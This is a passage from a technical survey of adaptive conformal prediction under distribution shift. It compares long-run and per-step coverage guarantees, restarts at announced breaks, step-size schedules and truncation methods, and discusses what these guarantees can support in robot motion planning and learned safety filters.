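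If the working level α_t is 0 or less, the method returns the whole space, so U_t stays the same while the allowance grows. If α_t is positive, the formula and the size of the buffer imply that U_{t−1} was below αt − c, so U_t stays below αt even after a miss. The certified sum therefore never exceeds the allowance, and neither does the sum of the true rates as long as the confidence limits hold.

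The drawback is a long start without usable intervals. Some of this is unavoidable. Before step 1/α, one certain miss would push the average above α, so any method with this guarantee must return an unbounded set with probability at least 1 − δ at each of those steps. For a 5% target, those are the first 19 steps. Fang's method takes longer. With α = δ = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and the most efficient of the three margins tested, c is about 15.5, and the first bounded set appears at step 310. Even if that set covers the outcome, it adds about 14.5 to the margin, so the next bounded set appears only around step 600.

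The target also allows useless strategies. The schedule with an empty set on every tenth day meets a 10% target with certainty, because the running average of its true miss rates never exceeds 10%. The guarantee does not limit the next day's risk either. If the true rates have averaged 8% over 1,000 days, the next 22 intervals could all be certain to miss without pushing the average above 10%.

### Fang's simulations

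Fang tested the method on simulated series of 10,000 steps, with a target miss rate of 5% and 500 repetitions. The forecasting model was a linear regression, refitted as the data arrived. After step 4,000, the average of the noise rose by two standard deviations. After step 7,000, it returned to zero, but the noise became three times as variable and the effect of one input changed sign. Fang knew the process that generated the data and could therefore calculate the true miss rate of every interval exactly.

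The table gives the highest average true miss rate reached at any time in the median repetition. The average covers the whole history in the first three rows and a recent window in the last two.

| Method and averaging period | Highest true average | Infinite intervals, steps 1–4,000 | Infinite intervals, after step 7,000 | Median finite width, after step 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, whole history | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | 13.16 |
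| ACI, whole history | 5.9% | 0% | 2% | 14.75 |
| Fang, whole history | 3.9% | 16% | 3% | 15.07 |
| Fang, latest half of the history | 2.5% | 46% | 7% | 16.64 |
| Fang, latest 500 steps | 0.1% | 96% | 96% | 18.70 |

With the whole-history version, the true average stayed below 5% in every repetition, although the guarantee allows failures in 5% of them. The method is conservative, since the true average peaked more than a percentage point below the target. After step 7,000, its finite intervals were only about 2% wider than ACI's.

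ACI exceeded the target in almost all repetitions, but the shifts contributed little to this. Its median peak was 6.0% without shifts and 5.9% with them. For split conformal prediction, which does not adjust after a miss, shifts raised the median peak from 5.4% to 7.9%.

### Why short windows make the sets uninformative

Average coverage over the whole history can be correct even if coverage was poor for a month, so an operator might prefer a guarantee for the latest 500 steps. Fang's method can provide one, but then almost all of its intervals are infinite.

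The sum of the true miss rates in a window is the running sum at its end minus the running sum at its start. Bounding this difference from above requires an upper limit on the end sum and a lower limit on the start sum, each with its own margin. Each margin reflects all the chance variation since monitoring began and grows at least as fast as the square root of t. The allowance for the window stays fixed at 25 misses with a 5% target, while the two margins together come to about 33 as soon as the window starts after the first bounded set.

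The method can then certify the window only trivially, by assuming that every bounded set will miss. It can therefore issue at most 25 bounded sets in any 500 steps and must return the whole space at least 95% of the time. In the simulations, it returned the whole space 96% of the time, even when the data never shifted.

The problem fades if the window grows faster than the square root of t. When the window was the latest half of the history, 46% of intervals were infinite in the first 4,000 steps and 7% after step 7,000. But at step 10,000 this window is 5,000 steps long, so average coverage over it is a poor measure of the operator's current risk.

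Fang concludes that a fixed window allows a meaningful guarantee only for a limited monitoring period. This may be too pessimistic for long windows, since a separate margin for each window would grow much more slowly than one that accumulates from the start. A 500-step window would still be difficult with a 5% target. Chance alone moves the number of misses by about 5 either way from the expected 25, and a guarantee for thousands of windows at once needs a margin several times as large.

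### A known break and two kinds of user

A stronger guarantee about the next step requires assumptions that connect that step to the past. Liang and colleagues assume that observations are independent and that their distribution drifts or changes at unknown times. They judge a method by the expected distance between its coverage given the past and 1 − α, summed over all steps. In the opening example, this distance is 10 percentage points every day, so the sum keeps growing even though the average coverage is correct.

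Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, studies an easier case in which the user knows the date of the change. For example, market operators announce rule changes, and central banks publish their meeting calendars. Li distinguishes two users. A dispatcher who bids on the next delivery period needs the next interval to have 90% coverage. An auditor who reviews a finished quarter needs 10% of that quarter's outcomes to be misses. Li proposes a different restart at the announced date for each user.

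For the dispatcher, the restarted quantile discards all scores from before the break and sets the cutoff from the n scores since. If these scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the expected distance between the interval's coverage and 90% is at most

0.8883/√n + 0.9/n.

After 49 scores, this bound is 14.5 percentage points, and a sharper version gives 11. The main term halves each time n quadruples. Li also proves that no method can improve on the 1/√n rate in the worst case, even if it knows the dates, because a small sample is not enough to reliably distinguish two score distributions that differ only near the 90% quantile. The two results agree on the rate, but the lower bound is only about 0.2 points after 49 scores, which leaves a wide range for the actual error.

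Unlike the split conformal method described earlier, this version interpolates between past scores without the usual correction to the rank, so its intervals are finite once it has two scores instead of nine. For evenly spread errors, the interval based on two scores has only 63% coverage on average. A dispatcher who needs at least 90% coverage immediately after the break should keep the correction and accept more infinite intervals.

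Dependence between scores can also make coverage given the past differ from average coverage. Li simulated a process in which each day's error repeats the previous day's with probability one half and is otherwise a fresh draw. After 1,000 scores, the cutoff's coverage was 1.3 points from 90% on average, but its coverage given the past was 9.1 points off. The next interval has a 95% chance of covering after a covered day and a 45% chance after a miss. Li's main bound still holds, with an extra factor of log n, when dependence fades quickly. But it applies to the cutoff's coverage across the whole distribution of scores, which equals coverage given the past only if the scores are independent.

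### The auditor's restart and ACI's recovery time

For the auditor, Li restarts ACI in its threshold form at the announced date. The earlier bound for bounded scores applies from that date, so the error in the share of misses over the next n steps is of order 1/n, no matter how the scores depend on one another. Li's preferred version also takes larger steps for a while and holds the cutoff above a small floor. This version keeps the 1/n rate only if the total correction from the floor stays bounded.

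The auditor's error can shrink faster because feedback can correct for chance variation in the number of misses. Even if an interval had exactly 90% coverage every day, its share of misses over 50 days would differ from 10% by about 3.4 points on average. ACI offsets excess misses by widening later intervals, which moves their coverage away from 90%. A faster rate does not always mean a smaller bound, and in the operator's case the auditor's bound is still about 20 points after 1,000 days, as calculated earlier.

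In Li's simulations, the two users' needs diverged. Over the first 50 forecasts after a shift of two noise standard deviations, the miss rate was off target by an average of 0.8 percentage points for restarted ACI, 3.2 for ordinary ACI and 4.9 for the restarted quantile. But by the 5,000th forecast, the coverage of restarted ACI's next interval was still off by an average of 6.5 points, while the restarted quantile's error had kept shrinking.

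The gain over ordinary ACI came from the larger steps after the break, which alone cut the error in the share of misses by 2.2 points. Li's version also moves the cutoff at the break to the quantile of all scores so far. That move alone raised the error by 0.4 points, which makes sense because those scores come from before the break.

Without a restart, ACI's cutoff climbs step by step to its new level after the scores jump. Li analyses step sizes proportional to 1/√T, where T is the planned length of the run. The recovery time then grows at least in proportion to √T, so a run 100 times as long needs at least ten times as many steps to recover. The restarted quantile's recovery time does not depend on T.

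### Results on simulated and real breaks

Li compared the next interval's coverage across seven methods. Only the two restarted methods knew the dates. The table gives the average distance from 90% coverage in percentage points, for three kinds of break:

| Method | Large simulated shift, 50th forecast | Texas market reform, 50th day | US interest-rate decisions, 10th day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted quantile | 3.5 | 9.1 | 12.8 |
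| Restarted ACI | 6.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| ACI | 8.1 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| DtACI | 8.1 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| SAOCP | 8.0 | 34.1 | 7.2 |
| Conformal PID | 6.3 | 19.4 | 7.7 |
| AgACI | 5.2 | 7.6 | 7.2 |

The simulated shift was five noise standard deviations. The restarted quantile came closest to 90% coverage, with an error of 3.5 points, compared with 5.2 for the best method that was not given the date. When Li announced a break that never happened, the restarted quantile had a larger error than DtACI, 3.6 points compared with 1.7, because it had discarded useful data.

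The interest-rate results show the same drawback. Li forecast daily changes in the ten-year US Treasury yield and restarted at each of 38 decisions, about 31 trading days apart. Most of these decisions changed the errors too little to justify restarting from scratch.

The figures for real data are also less certain. True coverage cannot be observed there, so Li counted how many of the later errors, up to the next break, fell within each cutoff. After the Texas reform, the comparison at the 50th day used 68 errors, and the difference between the restarted quantile and ACI could have been due to chance. After the interest-rate decisions, the typical comparison used only 20 errors.

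Li examined nine announced breaks, eight in electricity markets and one at the US central bank. Averaged over the period after each break, the restarted quantile's coverage was closer to 90% than ACI's on three breaks and further away on six. On three breaks, leaving the old cutoff unchanged worked best. These are point estimates for single events, so they don't establish a ranking, but they give little support for restarting at every announced date.

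Restarted ACI also seemed unlikely to help the auditor much. In simulations, it improved on ACI only when the break raised the 90% quantile of the errors by well over one standard deviation of the earlier errors. Only one of the nine breaks was large enough for such a gain to be detectable in the available data. Li inferred this by comparing the size of each break with the simulated gains, not by measuring improvement on the real series.

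That break came on 1 October 2021, when Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement. A 90% interval for the daily price in New South Wales, fixed beforehand, covered only 206 of the next 400 days, or 51.5%. Even with the date known, the best method's cutoff at the 50th forecast after the change covered only about 45% of the errors on the remaining 351 days. Errors must have grown considerably after those first weeks, which violates the restarted quantile's assumption that all errors after the break come from a single distribution. AgACI still finished the 400 days with a share of misses within 1.2 points of its target, because it kept adjusting its intervals as outcomes arrived.

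## What enforcing the average costs when the data are stable

After the market change in New South Wales, AgACI reached its long-run average because it kept correcting. Stable data have no shift to correct for, but the long-run guarantee still forces corrections because the number of misses varies by chance.

Suppose the grid operator's errors are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1 gigawatt. The correct cutoff is 0.9 gigawatts, and an operator who knows this gets exactly 90% coverage every day. The number of misses after T days still varies, with mean 0.1T and standard deviation √(0.09T), which is 30 after 10,000 days and 300 after a million.

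ACI in its threshold form, with a step size of η = 0.05, keeps the number of misses within (1 + 0.05)/0.05 = 21 of the target at all times. With the perfect cutoff, the chance that the number of misses is that close to the target is only 52% on day 10,000 and 6% on day one million. So ACI has to cancel out chance fluctuations, which it can do only by moving the cutoff away from 0.9. When the data are independent, a recent excess of misses doesn't help predict tomorrow's error, so each correction makes tomorrow's coverage worse.

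### Why constant steps never settle

If errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, coverage given the past equals the cutoff, so a cutoff of 0.85 gives 85% coverage. Each miss raises the cutoff by 0.045 and each covered day lowers it by 0.005, however long the method has been running. In their paper on decaying step sizes, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage given the past never converges when the step size is constant. With probability one, it keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. The result also requires independent data from one distribution and scores between 0 and a fixed limit B. The operator may retrain the model, as long as each day's score function depends only on earlier data.

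The proof uses the fact that very unlikely runs occur infinitely often in an endless sequence. In the operator's case, 23 misses in a row lift the cutoff from its lowest possible value to at least 1, where coverage is complete. While coverage is below 1 − ε, the chance of a miss each day is at least ε, so the chance that coverage rises above 1 − ε at some point in a block of 23 days is at least ε^23. This chance is tiny but does not shrink over time. In the other direction, about 210 covered days in a row bring the cutoff from its highest possible value to below 0.

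If the score function is fixed and α is a rational number, coverage equals exactly 0 and exactly 1 infinitely often. This happens because the cutoff can then take only finitely many values (here, the starting point plus or minus multiples of 0.005 gigawatts), so it cannot keep getting closer to an extreme without reaching it.

An event that happens "infinitely often" can still be extremely rare in practice. The same approximation as before gives the cutoff a standard deviation of about 0.047, so coverage is usually between 85% and 95%. It reaches 100% on about one day in a hundred, in line with the 1.1% of infinite intervals that Zaffran and colleagues found at this step size. But to fall directly from 0.9 to 0, coverage would have to keep falling through 180 covered days in a row. The probability of that is about 10^−85, so no operator will see it happen. In practice, constant steps on stable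 data lead to a coverage error of around 4 percentage points and an occasional infinite interval.

### Steady rolling coverage can be a bad sign

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared constant and decaying step sizes on two datasets, with a target miss rate of 10%. One was 45,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image recognition dataset, shuffled so that exchangeability held. The other was electricity demand in New South Wales over time, which had clear shifts. They used held-out data to estimate coverage given the past. As a benchmark, they used one fixed cutoff, chosen in hindsight to cover 90% of the whole series.

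Long-run coverage converged quickly for every method, so its plot showed no clear difference between them. Estimated coverage given the past oscillated with the constant step size of 0.05 but stayed close to 90% with decaying steps. However, rolling coverage over 1,000 steps fluctuated more with decaying steps than with the constant step size, though no more than with the cutoff chosen in hindsight.

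Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the steadiness to overcorrection. After several misses in a row, which can happen by chance, the constant-step method issues an overly wide interval to secure coverage. For the operator's evenly spread errors, chance moves the 1,000-day miss rate of a perfect cutoff by about 0.95 percentage points, while under ACI the rate typically moves by only about 0.13 points. A rolling curve much smoother than independent misses would produce suggests that the method is offsetting chance and making its intervals less accurate on individual days.

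### Letting the steps shrink

One remedy is to reduce the step size over time, for example with η_t = t^(−0.6). Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the cutoff then converges to the correct one on independent data, if the score function is fixed and only one cutoff gives the target coverage. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the cutoff can move any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise fades. If the scores also have a continuous distribution, coverage given the past converges to 1 − α. The same holds for a model retrained as data arrive, provided its scores converge.

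The price is a weaker long-run bound. When the steps never increase, the share of misses after T steps is within

(B + η_1)/(η_T T)

of its target. For B = 1 and η_t = t^(−0.6), this is 2T^(−0.4), so the number of misses may be off by up to 502 after 10,000 days and by 7,962 after a million, compared with 21 for the constant step size. This looser limit leaves ample room for ordinary chance variation of 30 and 300 misses.

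Small steps also make the cutoff slow to adapt. By day 10,000 the step size is 0.004. If a shift then raised all errors by half a gigawatt, the cutoff would need about 140 misses to catch up, compared with 12 under the constant step size. The operator can raise the step size again after a suspected shift, and a version of the bound still holds. That bound keeps shrinking as long as the increases are rare enough and the steps don't become too small between them.

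### The gap of an average and the average of gaps

To compare these costs, one needs a measure that does not let good and bad days cancel. Liang and colleagues and Gui and colleagues both use the cumulative error in coverage given the past,

Σ E|P(Y_t ∈ C_t(X_t) | past) − (1 − α)|,

summed over t = 1, …, T. The expectation averages over possible pasts. Ten days with coverage 10 points off add 1 to the sum, whether that coverage was too high or too low. Liang and colleagues call the sum regret, although it involves neither pinball loss nor a comparison with hindsight.

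They explain that long-run coverage measures how far the average coverage is from the target, while their criterion averages the distance from the target at each step. In the earlier case of 100% coverage on half the days and 80% on the rest, the average equals the 90% target, but coverage is off by 10 points every day. Their Fact 2.1 shows that small cumulative error guarantees accurate average coverage, but not the converse. By the triangle inequality, the average coverage probability differs from 1 − α by at most the cumulative error divided by T, so it converges to 1 − α if the cumulative error grows more slowly than T. The converse fails because the random rule that issues only whole-space and empty sets has perfect average coverage but a cumulative error of at least αT.

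This rule passed the earlier test of coverage given the past because that test measured coverage before the rule's random draw. Liang and colleagues treat the draw as part of the past, so with α = 0.1, coverage is 100% on nine days out of ten and 0% on the tenth, which adds an average of 0.18 a day.

The table gives approximate cumulative errors for the operator's evenly spread errors, calculated from how much each cutoff typically fluctuates. The methods start at or near the correct cutoff.

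| Method | Limit on excess or missing misses, day 10,000 | Same limit, day 1,000,000 | Cumulative error, day 10,000 | Cumulative error, day 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold form, constant step 0.05 | 21 | 21 | 380 | 38,000 |
| Threshold form, steps t^(−0.6) | 502 | 7,962 | 150 | 3,800 |
| Split conformal, all past errors | none | none | 50 | 480 |

After a million days, the average gap is 3.8 points with constant steps, 0.4 points with decaying steps and 0.05 points with split conformal prediction. Ranking the three methods by their long-run bounds gives the reverse order.

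A small cumulative error still does not ensure useful sets. Suppose demand lies between 30 and 70 gigawatts. The operator divides this range into 1,000 strips of 40 megawatts and puts the lower 36 megawatts of each into the prediction set. For any reasonably smooth distribution of demand, this set covers close to 90% of outcomes without using any data or randomness. Liang and colleagues limit the number of separate intervals in one of their theorems because of this construction. An ordinary interval around a forecast avoids the problem.

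### Restarting when coverage drifts

For data that are mostly stable but sometimes shift, Liang and colleagues propose DriftOCP, which leaves the cutoff alone until there is evidence against it. The method works in rounds of 3, 9, 27 and so on, tripling each time. Within a round the cutoff is fixed, at the quantile of the scores from the previous round. After each outcome, the method looks back over every stretch of the current round that ends today and computes

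|number covered − (1 − α)n|/√n,

where n is the length of the stretch. If this exceeds a threshold for any stretch, the method declares a drift and restarts with a short round, so that old scores soon drop out of the calibration. Looking at every stretch is important when coverage moves up and down, because deviations in opposite directions would cancel in a count that always began at the start of the round.

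With N changes at unknown times, the cumulative error is at most of order √((N + 1)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. When the distribution drifts smoothly, the order is

√T + V^(1/3) T^(2/3),

where V is the total drift. To compute V, one takes the largest difference between each day's cumulative distribution of scores and the next day's, and adds these up. Over 10,000 days, the first formula gives 100 with no change and 200 with three changes. The second gives about 560 for a total drift of 1. These figures omit constants, so they show how the error scales and not how large it is. Liang and colleagues also prove that no method that chooses its cutoff from past scores can achieve better rates in the worst case, apart from the logarithmic factors.

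The theorem's alarm threshold is 24√log(4τ), where τ is the step at which the round began. This is far too high for ordinary use. Even if every set missed from the first day, the statistic could not reach it in any of the first eight rounds, which last 9,840 steps. The experiments use a threshold of 4, which the statistic exceeds after 20 misses in a row. With that threshold, an alarm would come about 80 days after the tariff change that cut coverage from 90% to 45%. A drop to 80% would take about 1,600 days to detect.

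In simulations of 10,000 steps with this lower threshold, Liang and colleagues compared DriftOCP with ACI in four settings: sudden jumps in noise, a steady drift in the mean, gradually growing noise and no change. The best step size for ACI differed between settings. DriftOCP's cumulative error was comparable to that of ACI with the best step size chosen in hindsight.

The guarantee assumes that observations are independent, though their distribution may change, and that the scores come from models trained on separate data. A second version allows models trained on the same stream, but requires, among other things, that changing one of m training examples moves each prediction by at most a constant divided by m. Electricity demand on successive days is rarely independent, and Liang and colleagues leave dependent data to future work. DriftOCP also has no long-run guarantee on arbitrary data.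 If each error is larger than all earlier ones, intervals with cutoffs taken from past errors miss the true value every day.

### How tight a long-run limit can be before it costs anything

Gui and colleagues ask how small the cumulative error can be on stable data if the method must also satisfy a long-run limit on every sequence. They write E_T for the excess of misses over the target, Σ(err_t − α), and require

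|E_T|/T ≤ κT^(−β) for every T ≥ 1.

The exponent β, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the share of misses must approach its target, and κ is a constant of at least 1/2. The number of misses may therefore differ from its target by at most κT^(1−β). ACI with a constant step size satisfies the requirement with β = 1, because its bound on this difference does not grow with T. ACI with step sizes proportional to t^(−(1−β)) satisfies it for smaller β.

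The main result is that the best attainable cumulative error grows like

T^max(1/2, β).

In the worst case over independent data whose scores have no ties, the error grows at the same √T rate as without any long-run limit, as long as β is at most 1/2. Above 1/2, the error grows like T^β, so any further tightening of the limit makes the rate worse.

This formula combines two losses. The first comes from learning the right cutoff from data and is of order √T for any method, with or without a long-run limit. The second comes from enforcing the limit, and a method incurs it even if it knows the right cutoff. With that cutoff, the miss count fluctuates by an amount proportional to √T. The permitted range, κT^(1−β), grows faster than this if β is below 1/2, so the method rarely needs to intervene. If β is above 1/2, the range grows more slowly than the fluctuations, and the count repeatedly reaches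 the edge of the range by chance.

We can derive the second cost, T^β, by dividing the run into blocks of about T^(2−2β) steps. Within a block, chance moves the count by roughly the square root of the block's length, T^(1−β), which is as wide as the whole permitted range. The method must therefore depart from the perfect sets on about T^(1−β) steps in each block. There are about T^(2β−1) blocks, so it departs on about T^β steps in total.

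ACI does worse. Gui and colleagues show that its cumulative error grows like T^((1+β)/2) when the step size is proportional to t^(−(1−β)), with β strictly between 0 and 1, and the density of the scores stays between two positive constants over their range. The cutoff fluctuates around the correct value by about the square root of the step size, and adding up these fluctuations gives the exponent. The table shows both rates, with the permitted deviations for κ = 2.

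| β | Permitted deviation in misses, 10,000 steps | Permitted deviation, 1,000,000 steps | Best growth of the error | Growth for ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,262 | 31,698 | T^0.5 | T^0.65 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 2,000 | T^0.5 | T^0.75 |
| 0.7 | 32 | 126 | T^0.7 | T^0.85 |

For comparison, the standard deviation of a perfect method's count is 30 after 10,000 steps and 300 after a million. ACI's disadvantage is greatest at β = 0.5, where a million steps give 31,623 for T^0.75 and 1,000 for T^0.5. At β = 1 the two formulas give the same value, since no method can then avoid an error proportional to T. Constant-step ACI therefore oscillates partly because its guarantee is very tight, and a better algorithm could reduce the size of the oscillation but not its rate of growth.

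### Interfering only when the limit forces it

The method that attains the best rate runs split conformal prediction on all past scores and checks the count before each step. If a miss would push the excess above κt^(1−β), it issues the whole-space set. If a covered step would push the excess below −κt^(1−β), it issues the empty set. Otherwise, it leaves the split conformal set unchanged. Gui and colleagues call this truncation.

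With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the excess may be at most 50 on day 10,000. If it is 49.5, another miss would bring it to 50.4, so the operator gets an infinite interval that day. If it is 30, the operator gets the ordinary interval, whereas ACI would already have widened its intervals in response to the excess. Calibration still uses every score, including those from days with a forced infinite interval, so the interventions do not distort it.

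The limit holds on every data sequence by construction. To bound the cumulative error, the proof shows that switching one of the underlying method's outcomes between covered and missed changes at most two outcomes after truncation. Truncation can therefore at most double the error from learning, apart from the separate error that enforcing the limit adds.

With the tightest settings, β = 1 and κ = 0.5, the rule makes little use of the underlying method. For α = 0.1, it first issues four infinite intervals. After that, exactly one set in every ten is an ordinary interval, and the rest are either the whole space or empty. Enforcing the tightest possible long-run guarantee therefore gives almost the same sets as the schedule that ignores the data.

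### The simulation with 250,000 steps

Gui and colleagues tested the theory on a regression problem with a known distribution, in which the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct cutoff is 0.9, as it is for the operator. Each experiment had 500 runs of 250,000 steps.

With κ = 0.5, every run stayed within its limit at every step. For β = 0.3, truncation added almost nothing to the error of split conformal prediction. For β = 0.5 and 0.7, the added error grew roughly like √T and T^0.7, as predicted.

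The next experiment compared truncated split conformal prediction with ACI under the same long-run guarantee, with κ = 2. Even with the advantage of starting at the correct cutoff, ACI accumulated error faster for all three values of β, and its curves were consistent with the predicted rates. For β = 0.5, an approximate calculation gives a cumulative error after 250,000 steps of about 2,500 for ACI and about 240 for truncation. The average coverage error is then about 1 percentage point for ACI, which many users would not notice, and about 0.1 points for truncation.

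The comparison also leaves out the size of the sets. A whole-space set has 100% coverage, so it adds only 0.1 to the cumulative error, although the user learns nothing from it. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, enforcing the limit turns a hit into a miss or a miss into a hit in roughly 800 of 250,000 steps. This takes some 400 empty sets and about 4,000 whole-space sets, because only one whole-space set in ten replaces a set that would have missed. ACI spreads its corrections over many slightly wrong intervals, which may be easier to work with than a few unusable ones. Gui and colleagues suggest that future work should also consider the volume of the sets.

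### Limiting only the excess of misses

An operator who mainly worries about too many misses needs only the upper limit. Gui and colleagues allow different exponents for the upper and lower limits, and the smaller exponent determines the rate. A tight cap on excess misses, combined with a loose lower limit or no lower limit, therefore keeps the error at order √T.

For independent data and α = 0.1, a cap of only a few excess misses would produce about 2,400 whole-space sets in a million days. These sets would prevent about 240 misses, lowering the miss rate to about 9.98%. An equally tight limit in both directions would require interventions at a constant rate forever.

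Dropping the lower limit also avoids forced misses when forecasts are perfect. Under any two-sided limit with β above 0, at least αT − κT^(1−β) of the first T sets must miss, even if the outcome is the same every day and known in advance. ACI regularly issues empty sets in this situation because of the two-sided target, and no other algorithm with the same guarantee can avoid them.

### When the data stop being stable

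Truncated split conformal prediction is optimal only for independent data from one distribution. Suppose the operator uses it with κ = 2 and β = 0.5, and the new tariff doubles the errors after 1,000 stable days. The calibration pool consists almost entirely of old errors, so the interval barely widens and misses about half the outcomes. After roughly five months, the excess reaches its cap of about 68. From then on, about three in four intervals are infinite, and this share falls only as new errors slowly fill the pool. In the same five months, threshold-form ACI with a step size of 0.05 gigawatts would have raised coverage from 45% to about 89% with finite intervals.

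Truncation works with any underlying method, so the operator could apply it to DriftOCP or to a method that restarts at announced breaks. The long-run limit would still hold on every sequence. One open question that Gui and colleagues list is how informative the sets would remain under drift.

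## What these guarantees can support in safety-relevant deployment

The value of a long-run guarantee depends on how harm relates to the number and timing of misses. A robot that hits a pedestrian cannot undo the collision, but a grid operator whose interval misses can buy emergency power at short notice. For the grid operator, a limit on the number of misses therefore also limits cost.

### Three ways in which misses cause harm

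In the simplest case, harm adds up across misses and the user can recover from each one. Suppose emergency power costs the operator at most €50,000 per miss. ACI with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 allows at most 121 misses in 1,000 days, so the total is at most €6.05 million, whatever happens to demand. The operator could also promise an auditor that no more than 12.1% of those days' intervals will miss. Both claims require only that the operator learns every outcome and accepts infinite intervals when the method issues them. A forecast that next month's misses will cost €150,000 on average needs a further assumption, such as that next month's errors are exchangeable with past ones.

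A review budget is harder to guarantee than a limit on misses. If staff review every case with an uninformative set, limiting misses does not limit their workload, and on the most adversarial data they would review nine cases in ten.

Other harm depends on when the misses occur. Suppose a battery can make up for three missed days in a row but not four. The long-run guarantee allows runs of 23 misses from the usual starting level, and longer ones after a quiet period. If misses were independent with probability 10%, a run of four or more would begin only about once in 11,000 days, but that estimate requires both independence and a stable miss rate. Without them, the operator would have to issue an infinite interval after every third consecutive miss to rule out a fourth.

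When the first miss causes irreversible harm, long-run coverage supports almost no useful claim. If a crash ends the run at step 40, there are no later steps to bring the average miss rate down. Limiting the number of misses doesn't help, because on arbitrary data only sets that contain every possible outcome can guarantee zero misses. A useful claim needs an assumption about the next step, a known limit on the size of the errors, or a fallback that prevents harm even when the set misses.

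### A 1% risk repeated 100 times

Per-step validity is not enough for irreversible harm either. If each step has a 1% chance of a miss and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A robot that makes 15 decisions a second reaches 100 steps in under seven seconds.

Without independence, we can conclude even less from the 1% figure. The union bound, which adds up the risks of the separate steps, gives 100 × 1% = 100%, so it rules out nothing. With the same 1% risk at each step, the chance of at least one miss in a run can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if the robot misses on every step of one run in a hundred and on no step of the others, and 100% if every run contains exactly one miss at a random step.

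The union bound is useful only with a much smaller risk per step. To keep the risk over 100 steps at 1%, each step's risk must be at most 0.01%. Split conformal prediction then needs at least 9,999 past scores to produce a finite set.

### Covering a whole trajectory

A more direct approach is to calibrate on complete runs. Suppose an engineer has recorded 99 runs of 100 steps each. The score of a run is its largest prediction error, and the cutoff is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If the next run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, there is a 90% chance that none of its 100 errors exceeds the cutoff. This holds however the errors within a run depend on one another.

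This guarantee needs more data and wider regions. Each complete run provides only one score, so the engineer needs 99 runs, or 9,900 steps, to get as many scores as from 99 separate steps. If errors follow a normal distribution and are independent within a run, the cutoff is about 3.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for per-step coverage at the same 90% level. The engineer also has to fix the length of a run in advance, since longer runs tend to contain larger errors. By the same calculation as before, a fleet that makes 100 independent runs, each with a 1% risk of a miss, has a 63% chance of at least one miss.

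The controller can also break exchangeability between runs. A robot that uses the new regions will brake earlier or take other routes, so it may encounter situations that the recorded runs don't contain.

### Motion planning and conformal decision theory

Robotics researchers adopted adaptive conformal methods early, for example in Dixit and colleagues' *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022). *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes planners that build prediction regions around the forecast paths of moving agents, such as pedestrians. It uses these regions to construct shields, which restrict the robot's actions while it plans.

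If the robot always stays outside these regions, it can collide with a pedestrian only at a step where the region doesn't contain the pedestrian. Average coverage therefore limits the share of steps with a collision, but even one collision is unacceptable. The limit also depends on the planner finding a path outside the region at every step. When the region is the whole space, no such path exists, so the robot needs a separate fallback.

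Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust decisions directly instead of constructing prediction sets. Their method controls how cautiously the system acts through a single number, λ, which it updates based on the loss from past decisions. The loss can reflect how serious an outcome is, not just whether a miss occurred, so a near-collision can count for more than a small detour. They prove bounds on the average loss after finitely many steps and test the method in simulations of robot navigation, stock trading and manufacturing.

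The bound depends on a condition restated by Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*. There must be a setting λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most the target ε on every possible sequence. With step size η, the average loss after K′ steps, for any K′ of at least K, is then at most

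ε + (λ_1 − λ_safe + Kη)/(ηK′).

For example, if λ starts 1 above the safe setting, with η = 0.05 and K = 10, the extra term is 30/K′. With a target of 2%, the bound after 1,000 steps is then 2% + 3% = 5%.

The condition is demanding because the cautious setting has to work in the physical world. In ACI, a prediction set that contains every possible outcome covers the true one by definition, whatever the user does with the set. Here, a slow delivery robot might meet the condition by stopping, but an aircraft could not.

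### A learned safety filter

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* applies ACI to a controller that switches between a task policy, which pursues a goal and may be unsafe, and a backup policy, which tries to avoid failure. A neural network estimates a safety value for each state, and a positive value means the backup policy should still be able to avoid failure from that state.

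The method, ACoFi, estimates the safety value of the task policy's next action. After each step, it computes a second estimate from the new observation, and the score is the amount by which the first estimate exceeded the second. ACI turns past scores into a safety margin. If the next action's estimated value minus this margin is too low, the backup policy takes over.

The theorem in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* guarantees that, in the long run, the next state's estimated safety value is at or above the computed lower bound on at least 1 − α of all steps. The paper calls this a soft guarantee. Physical safety also requires the network's estimates to be right and the backup policy to work, and the theorem doesn't establish either condition. When ACI produces a whole-space set, the controller switches to the backup policy and the step counts as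 covered, even if the car then crashes.

The corollary also confuses a share of all steps with a share of the steps that use the task policy. The theorem implies that the task policy's violations make up at most α of all steps in the long run. The paper's further claim, that at least 1 − α of the steps that use the task policy are safe, doesn't follow. In one experiment with α = 0.1, the backup policy controlled about 463 of 1,000 steps. If all 100 permitted misses fell on the other 537, the miss rate under the task policy would be about 19%.

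ACoFi can also allow many misses in a row after a long run of covered steps, because it replaces empty sets with a margin of zero and its stated update puts no upper limit on the working level. With the α = 0.2 and step size of 0.05 used in the first experiment, 1,000 covered steps would raise the level from 0.2 to 10.2. About 255 consecutive misses could then follow before the method forced a switch, and the margin would stay at zero for the first 230. The paper suggests carrying the adaptation from one task to the next, which would also carry over the raised level, though clipping the level at 1 would limit this effect.

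The paper tested ACoFi on two simulated cars. The first had to avoid two obstacles, with its speed and steering disturbed in some scenarios. The second, from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, had to navigate using camera images. The table gives the average number of steps per run on which the estimated safety value was too low.

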